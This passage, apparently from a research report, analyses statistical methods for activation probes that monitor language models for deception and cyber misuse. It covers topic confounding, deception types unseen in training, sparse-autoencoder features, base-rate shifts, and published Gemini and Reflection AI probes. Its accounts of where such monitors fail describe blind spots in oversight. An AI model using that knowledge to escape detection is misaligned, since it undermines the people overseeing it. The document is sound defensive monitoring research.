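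| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Default prompts about an "honest person" and a "deceptive person" | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific probe for each dataset, chosen after the test | 0.797 |

Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained much more information than any of these probes extracted.

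Choosing the best of many probes after the test would raise the average even if the types were meaningless. To check for this, Natarajan and colleagues chose a probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. The chosen probe ranked first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance. On artificial datasets built around a single type, the matching probe ranked among the top three for 8 of the 16 types and beat the default probe for 12. The scores for several types were also strongly correlated, so the 16 types probably correspond to fewer than 16 directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar mixture for truth. After removing the directions that worked across domains, it found others that worked well in one domain but performed close to chance elsewhere.

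If the training data have labels for the types, each type s gets its own SR score z_s. Assuming that a transcript contains at most one type, the odds of deception at given covariate values are

odds = sum over s of (π_s/π₀) · exp(z_s − a_s),

where π_s is the frequency of type s, π₀ is the frequency of honest transcripts and a_s is the normalising term. The largest z_s − a_s usually dominates the sum, so a transcript is suspicious if it looks strongly like any one type.

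A single deception label instead gives the average of the types' loadings. Suppose two equally common types each move a different coordinate by 3 noise units. The averaged score has an AUROC of 0.93, and taking the larger of the two separate scores gives 0.97. If the operator knew which type to look for, the matching score would give 0.98. All of these scores would have an AUROC of 0.5 on a third type that moved neither coordinate. A team should therefore test its monitor on types of deception left out of the training data.

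### Curved and circular features

Inverse regression with a numerical label requires the average activation to move along a straight line, with equal steps for equal changes in the label. A yes-or-no label always meets this requirement, because two averages always lie on a line. The requirement can fail for labels such as length, date or severity.

Some of these follow curves. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) describes a model that represents the number of characters in a line of text as a position along a curve and uses it to determine where to break the line. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that colours lie on a curved surface. The best-known example is the days of the week, whose average activations form a circle in calendar order. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026)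 treats such circles as continuous and finds that distances along them approximately match distances between the model's outputs.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) casts doubt on the continuous interpretation. It moved activations around the weekday circle at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states. Mentioning a time of day shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. In ordinary web text, the activations clustered around the seven days and left the spaces between them empty.

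This distinction affects how to code the label for an SR projection. Separate yes-or-no columns for the days can represent seven states in any arrangement. A continuous curve needs several bins or a flexible function of the label.

Using a single column for length can create a false deception loading. Suppose a coordinate averages 1 in medium-length transcripts and 0 in short and long ones, and deception has no effect on it. Suppose also that 80% of deceptive transcripts and 20% of honest ones are medium-length, with the rest of each group split evenly between short and long. A straight line fitted to length has a slope of zero, so the adjustment removes nothing and the regression gives deception a loading of 0.6. Replacing the length column with three categories reduces the loading to zero. Refitting with categories is also a good general test for this problem.

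### Tokens from the same text

Taddy's method gains much of its precision by treating every word as a separate observation. That assumption doesn't hold for token activations, because each one depends on the earlier tokens in the transcript. The reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found are an extreme example, since the same question and answer produced different activations after different conversations.

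Suppose there are n transcripts of m tokens each, every transcript has a single label, and the noise at any two tokens of a transcript has correlation ρ. For estimating a loading, the data are worth

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent tokens. With 100 transcripts of 500 tokens and ρ = 0.1, the 50,000 activations are worth only 982. However long the transcripts are, each is worth at most 1/ρ, or ten, independent tokens.

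Treating tokens from the same transcript as independent makes standard errors too small and can leave loadings in the model that rest on only one or two transcripts. It also makes a score summed over tokens overconfident, because the sum counts repeated evidence more than once. If some tokens of a transcript are in the training set and others are in the test set, a probe can do well on the test set by recognising the transcript rather than the concept.

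Medical researchers face the same problem with repeated scans. *GeoSAE* (Nerrise, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used 13,218 brain scans from 1,974 people and kept all of a person's scans on the same side of each split. A team working with transcripts should likewise keep each transcript's tokens together, and keep transcripts that share a template together too. It can measure the dependence between tokens by computing standard errors twice, once by resampling tokens and once by resampling whole transcripts. If the second is seven times the first, the data contain about a forty-ninth as much information as the same number of independent tokens would.

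### More coordinates than examples

Even if every other assumption holds, the loadings and the noise covariance Σ still have to be estimated. Bürger and colleagues had between 164 and 1,496 statements per topic in their affirmative datasets, and each activation had 4,096 coordinates. With fewer statements than coordinates, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, and the SR score needs that inverse.

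Having slightly more examples than coordinates isn't enough either. Consider Gaussian data with one label, n independent examples split evenly between the classes and d coordinates. If the best possible score separates the classes by s noise units, a score with estimated weights separates new examples by about

s · √(1 − d/n) · s/√(s² + 4d/n).

The first square root comes from errors in the covariance and the last factor from errors in the means. With s = 3 and d = 4,096, the best possible AUROC is 0.98.

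| Independent examples | AUROC on new examples |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.78 |
| 8,192 | 0.91 |
| 40,960 | 0.98 |

Few teams have 40,960 independent transcripts of deception. Those with fewer can blend the estimated covariance with a diagonal matrix, or first reduce the activations to a few hundred directions. Both methods introduce some bias, and reducing the activations may discard the target concept if it accounts for little of their variation.

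To see how unstable the weights are, the team can split the transcripts in half and fit a projection to each half. If the two resulting scores rank different new transcripts as most suspicious, the team needs more data or a simpler model. Plotting held-out AUROC against the number of training transcripts shows whether collecting more would help.

### Fitting word-count models to sparse autoencoder features

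Most features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are zero for any one token and the rest are positive, so the data look more like word counts than the original activations do. A team could fit an SR projection to them as follows:

1. Run each transcript through the model and the SAE, and count the tokens on which each feature is active.
2. For each feature, fit a Poisson regression of this count on deception and the covariates, as in Taddy's distributed regression, with the number of tokens as the transcript's length.
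3. Add an L1 penalty, with a lighter one for the covariates than for deception.
4. Multiply each count by the feature's deception loading and add up the results to get the SR score.
5. On separate transcripts, fit a small forward regression that predicts deception from the score, the covariates and the transcript's length.

The computation is modest. With 16,384 features and ten labels, there are 163,840 loadings, about a thousandth of the number in Taddy's Yelp study, and the regressions can run in parallel.

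The Poisson model fits some features poorly. A feature can be active at most once per token, so a logistic regression on tokens suits a common feature better. For a rare feature, the hurdle model that Kelly and colleagues used for newspaper phrases can separately model whether the feature appears and how often it recurs. Neither model includes activation strength. A team could add it by treating the logarithms of the positive values as Gaussian, which adds another SR score. Putting the raw values into a Poisson regression can still give useful loadings, but the sufficiency theorem no longer applies.

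Dependence between features is a more serious problem. Fitting a separate regression for each feature assumes that the features are independent given the labels. If two features are always active together, the score counts their evidence twice. The Gaussian formula accounts for this through the inverse covariance matrix, but the Poisson formula has no equivalent. Some SAEs also create dependence by keeping a fixed number of features active per token, so one feature can become active only if another drops out.

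An SAE's set of features, called its dictionary, is also somewhat arbitrary. Nerrise and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same layer of a brain-scan model. With standard training, 23 features were ever active, compared with 161 under a method that encouraged similar scans to have similar features. A score that is sufficient for one dictionary may not be sufficient for another. It may not be sufficient for the original activation either, because an SAE reconstructs the activation imperfectly. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) cites evidence that reconstruction quality depends partly on the curvature of the data, so curved features could be a problem here too.

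### What studies of sparse features have found

The brain-scan study is a medical example of partial association with SAE features. Ageing affects both the brain and the risk of Alzheimer's disease, so many features correlate with the disease only through age. Nerrise and colleagues labelled each feature by its partial correlation with clinical variables:

(r_fc − r_fa r_ca) / √((1 − r_fa²)(1 − r_ca²)),

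where r_fc is the rank correlation between the feature and the clinical variable, and r_fa and r_ca are their rank correlations with age. If these are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, the partial correlation is zero, and age accounts for the whole association.

Sixteen of the features predicted, with an AUROC of about 0.75, which patients with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's. This was only slightly better than the 0.73 from using all 768 coordinates of the original representation. Features linked to other illnesses did no better than chance. The labelling and the prediction used the same main cohort because the second cohort had only 11 patients who developed the disease. The method controls only for age and examines one feature at a time, so it doesn't combine the features into a sufficient score.

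In *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, Zhong, Keith and Field (2026) used SAE features as the covariates. They trained an SAE with 128 features on text embeddings of 18,331 newsgroup posts, then simulated a treatment and an outcome that both depended on a post's topic. In one version, posts about computing had an 88% chance of receiving the treatment and other posts had a 50% chance. The true treatment effect was 2, and the methods had to estimate it without the topic as an input.

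Matching compares treated and untreated posts with similar features. Double machine learning is the method Holland and colleagues used in Glyph. Coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect.

| Adjustment | Bias | Coverage | Treated posts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.153 | 0% | All |
| Topic model with matching | 0.115 | 0% | 2.2% |
| Embeddings with double machine learning | 0.187 | 0% | All |
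| SAE features with matching | 0.036 | 91% | 0.3% |
| Selected SAE features with matching | 0.031 | 65% | 15.3% |
| SAE features with double machine learning | 0.048 | 0% | All |

Matching on SAE features removed most of the bias, but it found matches for very few treated posts. The results were less clear for 62,007 European Union legal texts, each of which could have several of five labels. Double machine learning with SAE features still left a bias of 0.132, compared with 0.286 without adjustment. Matching reduced the bias to about 0.03 but kept less than 1% of the treated texts. A topic model with matching reduced the bias about as much and kept 21%.

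In the newsgroup data, the number of features selected ranged from 22 to 109 of the 128 across simulations. Zhong and colleagues attribute this instability to many features carrying the same information about the topic.

These results suggest that SAE features could stand in for unlabelled covariates. However, Zhong and colleagues assume that the text comes before the treatment. In a deception monitor, deception shapes the text, so some features are mediators or direct signs of deception. Adjusting for every feature that correlates with deception would remove the signal the monitor relies on.

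A large loading also doesn't mean that changing the feature will change the model's behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that observed activations and outputs do not, in general, determine the effect of an intervention. They argue that two functions can agree on every activation that natural prompts produce and still have different slopes in a direction along which those activations never vary. If an intervention moves the activation in that direction, we can't tell from the observations which slope is right.

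When Guo and colleagues set single features to zero in four combinations of model and SAE, predictions from the model's gradients had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for predictions from linear probes. SR loadings come from the same kind of observational data as the probes, so the same limit applies to them. This counts against using the loadings to decide which features to edit, but not against using them for monitoring, which needs only an association that persists in deployment.

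### A check on the whole model

Under the model, once the deception score and the covariates are known, the rest of the activation gives no further information about deception. A team can test this directly with two forward regressions:

- **Short model:** predict deception from the SR score and the covariates.
- **Long model:** predict deception from the SR score, the covariates and the full activation, with a penalty to limit overfitting.

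Both regressions should allow the covariates to have a flexible effect, because the normalising term and the prior can depend on them in complicated ways. The team should fit the loadings on one set of transcripts, fit the two regressions on a second, and compare their predictions on a third. If the long model predicts deception clearly better on the third set, the estimated score isn't sufficient. Taddy did an informal version of this check on Yelp reviews, and the full text predicted no better than the SR scores.

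Zhong and colleagues use a similar test to select features. They compare a model containing the chosen features with one containing all 128, and add more features if a likelihood-ratio test rejects the smaller model. The standard version of this test is unreliable with 4,096 coordinates and a few hundred transcripts. It is safer to compare held-out prediction errors and estimate their uncertainty by resampling whole transcripts.

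A failed check doesn't show which assumption is wrong, and the cause may just be poorly estimated loadings. If the gap shrinks as the team adds training transcripts, estimation error is probably the cause. If the gap persists, the team can add interactions, squares or separate types of deception one at a time to see which helps.

Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. A linear long model can't detect evidence in the squares of the coordinates, and a small dataset may hide a real improvement. More importantly, the check can't detect an unlabelled confounder. In the two-concept example, a team that had never labelled topic would get roughly the ordinary linear discriminant, and adding the full activation to a linear model would hardly improve its predictions on the training mix. The score would still fail when the mix reversed, and only tests against specific confounders can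 reveal that.

### Nonlinear reductions and their costs

If the check fails because the evidence isn't linear, a more flexible method may help. Adding every square and product of the coordinates would require millions of terms, so recent methods use neural networks instead. In *Neural Networks Perform Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, Xu and Yu (2025) use a network whose first layer compresses the data into a few weighted sums, which the later layers can combine in any way. They prove that, under certain conditions, the first layer recovers the weighted sums that determine the label's expected value.

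*FlowSDR* (Dong, Mcalinn and colleagues, 2026) also learns a few weighted sums, but it models the label's whole distribution, not just its average. In one simulation with ten inputs and 2,000 examples, one direction affected only the label's spread. On an error scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst possible), an established method that models only the average scored 0.91, while FlowSDR scored 0.06.

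These methods need many examples for each input variable. FlowSDR's error rose from 0.04 with five variables to 0.11 with 20, and Xu and Yu's simulations used at most 30. Activations have thousands of coordinates, so a team would probably have to reduce that number first, which could discard the evidence it was looking for. It would also have to choose the number of weighted sums, and a monitor that combines several is harder to inspect.

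The flexible methods also lack one of the main advantages of inverse regression, which is that an operator can replace the prior after a correlation shift. An SR projection allows this because its log-odds formula separates how common deception is in the training data from what deception does to the activations. Both flexible methods are forward regressions, which learn the two together, so the operator may have to collect new labelled transcripts and retrain the model.

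## When a monitor should read the partial association

Being able to replace the prior after a correlation shift helps only an operator who expects such a shift. If the joint distribution of activations, target and covariates is the same in deployment as in training, and the operator just wants to detect as many cases as possible, the monitor should use the covariates as evidence.

This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. For each activation, the likelihood ratio is its probability among harmful requests divided by its probability among harmless ones. According to the lemma, flagging the activations with the highest ratios catches the most harmful requests at any given false-positive rate. Suppose a rule flags a group of activations with a ratio of 2 and passes a group with a ratio of 5, and each group accounts for 1% of harmless requests. Flagging the second group instead of the first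 keeps the false-positive rate the same but catches 5% of harmful requests instead of 2%. The probability that a request is harmful rises with the likelihood ratio, so ranking activations by that probability gives the same order.

The ratio includes everything the activation reveals, and topic counts as much as wording. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, compare this with medical diagnosis, where a positive test means less if the disease is rare among people with the patient's background. Taddy noted that marginal scores can work just as well for simple predictions. A covariate-invariant score also loses some separation even when nothing shifts.

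The predictive case is strongest when an alert has minor consequences. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which a first-stage alert sends the exchange to a second classifier instead of refusing it, so the first stage can flag more traffic. If topic helps the first stage find harm, there is little reason to control for it.

A monitor has more reason to read the partial association if the correlation shifts, if mistakes on unusual cases are especially serious, or if someone offers the score as evidence that the model represents the target itself.

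### When topic is weaker evidence than in training

Suppose a team trains a misuse monitor on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and the mix then changes in deployment:

| Quantity | Training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of all requests | 50% | 1% |
| Security share of harmful requests | 90% | 90% |
| Security share of harmless requests | 10% | 30% |
| Likelihood ratio of a security topic | 9 | 3 |
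| Likelihood ratio of any other topic | 1/9 | 1/7 |
| Harmful share of security requests | 90% | 2.9% |
| Harmful share of other requests | 10% | 0.14% |

Topic is still evidence of harm in deployment, since security requests are about 20 times as likely to be harmful as other requests. But a marginal score fitted to the training data adds log 9 for a security topic when it should add log 3, which overstates the evidence by log 3, or 1.1. For other topics, it subtracts log 9 when it should subtract log 7.

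These errors can reverse the ranking of two requests. The partial evidence is the log-likelihood ratio of the activation with the topic held fixed, which equals the SR score minus its normalising term. Suppose this evidence multiplies the odds of harm by 20 for a security request and by 1,000 for a request on another topic. With the training ratios included, the combined multipliers are 180 and 111, so the security request ranks higher. With the deployment ratios, they are 60 and 143, so the other request ranks higher, and the actual probabilities of harm are 38% for the security request and 59% for the other.

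How much this matters overall depends on the mix of requests. Suppose the partial evidence separates harmful from harmless requests by two noise units, and the operator sets each threshold to flag 1% of harmless requests in deployment.

| Score | Detection rate, all harmful requests | Detection rate, harmful requests on other topics | False-positive rate, harmless security requests |
|---|---|---|---|
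| Partial evidence plus training topic ratio | 51% | 2% | 3.3% |
| Partial evidence plus deployment topic ratio | 51% | 9% | 3.2% |
| Partial evidence alone | 37% | 37% | 1.0% |

The outdated topic ratio hardly affects total detection here, and dropping topic altogether would be much worse. But the operator has to reset the threshold. A threshold that flags 1% of harmless requests on the training mix would flag 3% in deployment, because more of the harmless requests there are about security. If the monitor used only the partial evidence, the rate would stay at 1%.

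A larger shift changes the ranking of the scores. At a company where 95% of harmless requests concern security, the score with the training topic ratio detects 34% of harmful requests at the same false-positive rate. Partial evidence alone detects 37%, and adding the current topic ratio raises this to 38%.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, note that misuse is common in benchmarks built to study it but rare in the real world. They therefore report the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate instead of the F1 score, which depends on how common misuse is. With a detection rate of 51% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of alerts that are correct falls from 98% when half of all requests are harmful to 34% when 1% are, and to 0.5% when one in 10,000 is.

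### Adding current base rates

The log-odds identity lets an operator keep the partial evidence and replace the base rates. Sun and colleagues do this without fitting an inverse regression, and their method doesn't need the topic label at run time. They train a classifier to predict the target and the covariate together, then calculate

new probability of each combination ∝ (classifier's output / training frequency) × deployment frequency.

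The division removes the training base rates and leaves the evidence from the activation. Adding up the combinations that contain the target gives its probability. Here is the calculation for one invented request in the security example:

| Combination | Classifier's output | Training frequency | Deployment frequency | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, security | 80% | 45% | 0.9% | 2.2% |
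| Harmful, other topic | 2% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Harmless, security | 10% | 5% | 29.7% | 81.0% |
| Harmless, other topic | 8% | 45% | 69.3% | 16.8% |

The probability of harm falls from 82% to 2.2%. Correcting only for the overall rate of harm would have given 4.4%, so also correcting for the change in topic halves the estimate.

When the deployment frequencies are unknown, Sun and colleagues estimate them from unlabelled deployment data. They start with the training frequencies, use them to recalculate the probabilities for every example, average those probabilities to get better frequency estimates, and repeat. This works only if the classifier is well calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the cases it gives an 80% probability are positive.

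They tested the method on chest X-rays, with fluid around the lungs as the target and the patient's sex as the covariate. Sex was easier to read from the image embeddings (AUROC 0.97) than the disease was (0.86). They trained on data in which the two were strongly correlated and tested on 21 mixes, from strongly correlated to strongly anticorrelated. An ordinary classifier got steadily worse as the mix moved away from the training mix. Classifiers designed to be invariant performed about equally well on every mix. The updated classifier matched them when sex and disease were unrelated and beat them on the other mixes, because sex was then useful evidence about the disease.

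The results on other benchmarks were mixed. On bird photographs where the background often matched the species, updating raised average accuracy from 93.2% to 95.2%. On online comments labelled for toxicity, the updated classifier reached 85.0%, compared with 88.0% for the ordinary one.

A misuse monitor would be a harder case. In the security example, only one request in 1,000 is both harmful and about another topic, so a batch of 512 unlabelled requests would usually contain none. The method also assumes that the activations for each combination of target and covariate keep the same distribution, so updating the base rates won't correct the score if people start making new kinds of harmful request.

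### When mistakes on unusual cases cost more

The Neyman–Pearson lemma weights all false positives equally and all missed cases equally, but an operator may consider some worse than others. In the security example, harmless security requests come largely from people who defend systems for a living. If errors are independent, someone who makes 50 such requests has an 80% chance of at least one false alert under the score that includes the deployment topic ratio, and a 39% chance under partial evidence alone.

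Harmful requests on other topics are the other unusual case. The score with the deployment topic ratio detects only 9% of them, because it flags them only when the evidence is much stronger. Using partial evidence alone detects 37% of them but lowers total detection from 51% to 37%. An operator who finds that loss too large can give topic a smaller weight instead of removing it.

Sun and colleagues showed the benefit on real data. They trained classifiers as if every combination of class and covariate were equally common. Across four benchmarks, accuracy on the worst-performing combination was 2.6 to 11.1 percentage points higher than with ordinary training.

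### When the score is evidence about the model

A high AUROC on deployment data supports the claim that a score finds harmful requests, even if the score relies on topic. Claiming that the model represents harmfulness and that the score measures it requires evidence that the score changes with harmfulness when the topic stays the same.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes for malicious requests had learned instruction patterns and trigger words rather than harmfulness. Simple methods based on short word sequences performed about as well as the probes.

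Psychologists call the relevant requirement discriminant validity, meaning that a measure doesn't capture something it isn't supposed to. For instance, depression and anxiety often occur together, so a depression questionnaire may mostly detect anxiety. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) recommends testing both discriminant validity and incremental validity, which is whether a measure adds anything to what is already available. It describes these as the most useful checks for ruling out text measures that merely track topic or style.

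Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turns the requirement into a statistical test. To pass, an algorithm must predict its intended outcome better than one it shouldn't predict, after being calibrated separately for each. The null hypothesis is that the algorithm fails, so a small or noisy dataset can't establish validity by accident. In a study of university admissions, the test established discriminant validity with respect to gender but not race. Coston argues that developers who can't establish validity should reconsider the prediction task, not just adjust the model.

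The test is easy for a concept probe to pass because it compares two outcomes without holding either fixed. In the two-concept example, we trained a linear discriminant on the original mix. Deception moved its score by 1.41 and topic moved it by 1.28, so it predicts deception slightly better than topic. It would pass the test with enough data, although nearly half of its response is to topic.

Checking that the score responds to the target isn't enough either. Klein also used restaurant reviews that people had rewritten to reverse only the opinion of the service. Every "service" probe with an AUROC within 0.01 of the best responded about as much as it should, by 0.84 to 1.19 times the gap between the classes. But the same probes' responses to a change in the opinion of the food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

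An operator who can keep measuring a monitor's performance on current, labelled traffic has good reason to judge it only by how well it finds harm, whatever its score measures. This reason is weaker when labels are scarce or arrive late, because a score that depends on topic can then get worse without anyone noticing. A partial score is safer then, but only with respect to the covariates the team has labelled.

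### When controlling does harm

Some covariates are part of what makes a request harmful. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) sort security techniques into three groups when they write objectives for their training data. They treat defensive work such as developing patches as always harmless, credential theft as always harmful, and dual-use techniques such as network scanning as harmful only if the purpose is. If a team controlled for technique, it could compare harmful and harmless requests only within the dual-use group. Its partial score would discard the fact that a request concerns credential theft, which is why the request is harmful.

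This overlap is hard to avoid in language. Klein treated negation as a covariate of negative opinion in product reviews, but replacing "not good" with "bad" can also make the opinion stronger. Edits to negation changed the scores by similar absolute amounts whether or not the training data linked negation to opinion. Some of that change may correctly reflect a difference in opinion, so a probe that eliminated it might measure opinion less well.

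Whether to control for a mediator depends on which cases the operator most wants to detect. Suppose a harmful request makes the model prepare a refusal, and the refusal changes the activations. Controlling for refusal would discard useful evidence of harm. But the most dangerous requests are the ones the model doesn't refuse, and a monitor that relies on signs of refusal will tend to miss them. If the operator mainly wants to detect those requests, controlling for refusal may be right.

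The way a team collects data can introduce a collider, as in the earlier example of reviewers who flagged transcripts that looked deceptive or were about money. Training on a random sample of all traffic avoids this problem.

A covariate can also determine the target so nearly that few cases remain to compare. With 10,000 training requests, half of them harmful, the 90% and 10% shares in the security example leave 500 harmful requests on other topics and 500 harmless security requests as exceptions. If the shares were 99.9% and 0.1%, only ten exceptions would remain, and the estimated partial association would depend almost entirely on them. Collecting more exceptions would then help far more than a better statistical adjustment.

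### How two cyber-misuse monitors handle topic

Google DeepMind and Reflection AI have both published detailed accounts of probes for cyber misuse. Both teams trained on harmless material that resembles harmful material, which weakens the correlation between topic and harm, but neither included topic as a covariate.

Suppose the training set in the security example has 1,000 harmful requests, 900 of them about security, and 1,000 harmless ones, 100 of them about security. Adding 286 harmless security requests reduces the topic's likelihood ratio from 9 to the deployment value of 3, which can be enough for a good predictive monitor on current traffic. Making topic and harm unrelated would require adding 8,000 instead of 286.

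Hard examples also differ from explicit control in that teams choose them because they look harmful, so they aren't typical of harmless security requests. Adding them changes the distribution of activations within the topic as well as the topic's frequency, and an operator can't undo the change in distribution by substituting new base rates.

#### The Gemini probes

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect cyber-attack requests in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. Their hard negatives are harmless security prompts that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Security experts selected and labelled the single-turn examples. The team also generated conversations that seem to build up to an attack but never do.

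Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 5 for missed attacks, 2 for false positives on hard negatives and 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts. The heavy weight on ordinary prompts reflects how rare attacks are. If 1% of prompts were attacks, weights of 50 and 5 would suit an operator who considers a missed attack about ten times as bad as a false alert. According to the team's list of data splits, the validation data contained no hard negatives, so the weight on hard negatives could affect the final test score but not the choice of threshold.

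The table compares the probe the team selected for further study against a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash classifying the same requests. The last column shows the same type of probe with a weight of 1 on missed attacks. The team started with this weight and raised it to 5 because too many attacks went undetected.

| Error rate | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Probe with lower weight on missed attacks |
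|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% | 2.0% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% | 1.6% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.7% |

The selected probe clearly detects more than topic, since it passed 93% of the short hard negatives, but it still flagged them almost ten times as often as ordinary prompts. This could mean it relies too much on topic. It doesn't prove a fault, because even the best predictive score in the security example had a much higher false-positive rate on harmless security requests than on other harmless requests. The threshold also has a large effect on these errors. With the lower weight on missed attacks, the probe flagged less than a third as many short hard negatives but missed nearly twice as many short attacks.

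#### Reflection AI's probe

Alfano and colleagues built a probe for Reflection AI's model Beam that gives a score at every token. It is a small recurrent network, not a linear probe, so its score can depend on earlier parts of the conversation. They divided 52,387 conversations into about 1.04 million chunks, such as one request or one action, and used a language model to label each chunk. Of these chunks, 22% were harmful. They gave harmful and harmless chunks equal total weight in training, so the raw score doesn't reflect how common harm is in deployment.

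They set the thresholds on separate validation data. User requests and model responses have different score distributions even when harmless, so each type got its own threshold. This explicitly corrects for one covariate, much as subtracting the topic's shift corrects an SR score. They then moved both thresholds together until the probe flagged at most 5% of the harmless conversations.

At that setting, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test data, while a text monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 detected 72.7%. The gap was much smaller for whole conversations containing harm, of which the probe flagged 94.1% and Kimi K3 flagged 92.6%, so the probe's main advantage is in locating the harm. The probe also flagged more harmless chunks, 10.8% compared with 7.2%, because the calibration equalised false positives for conversations and not for chunks. It still did better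 when Alfano and colleagues compared the two monitors at equal chunk false-positive rates below 10%.

Most of those false positives came from conversations that contained harm elsewhere. The probe flagged 21.0% of harmless chunks in such conversations, but only 0.8% of chunks in entirely harmless ones. A high score that carries over from one chunk to the next is useful evidence when deciding which conversations to review, but interrupting the model because of it can be a mistake, since the model may have refused the harmful request. Some of the 21.0% may be labelling errors, because many of the flagged chunks looked harmful when the researchers read them.

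A comparison of two kinds of training label shows the same trade-off. In each of three matched pairs of training runs, one probe was trained with a label for each chunk and the other with one label per conversation. The table gives the results for one pair. Its scores are AUROC restricted to false-positive rates below 10%, where 0.5 is chance.

| Training labels | Harmful requests | Harmful responses | Whole conversations |
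|---|---|---|---|
| One per chunk | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| One per conversation | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.958 |

Chunk labels let the probe compare harmful and harmless chunks from the same conversation. These chunks usually share a topic, a user and a writing style, so chunk labels provide some of the control that matched pairs do. Conversation labels let the probe use anything that distinguishes harmful conversations, and they gave slightly better results for whole conversations.

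A threshold that works for one mix of harmless traffic may not work for another. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 0.6% of harmless sessions from a separate set of ordinary coding work, 6.9% of harmless conversations from deployment data and 19.3% of those from the security company Gray Swan (this last figure is imprecise). An operator who moved the monitor from general coding to security work would need to recalibrate it.

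A probe trained only on conversations from the team's synthetic campaign scored 0.698 on chunks from deployment and outside vendors, while one trained on a broader mixture of similar size scored 0.836. But the mixture differed in many ways, so we can't attribute the gain to hard harmless examples. Neither team reports retraining its probe without those examples, which would measure their contribution directly.
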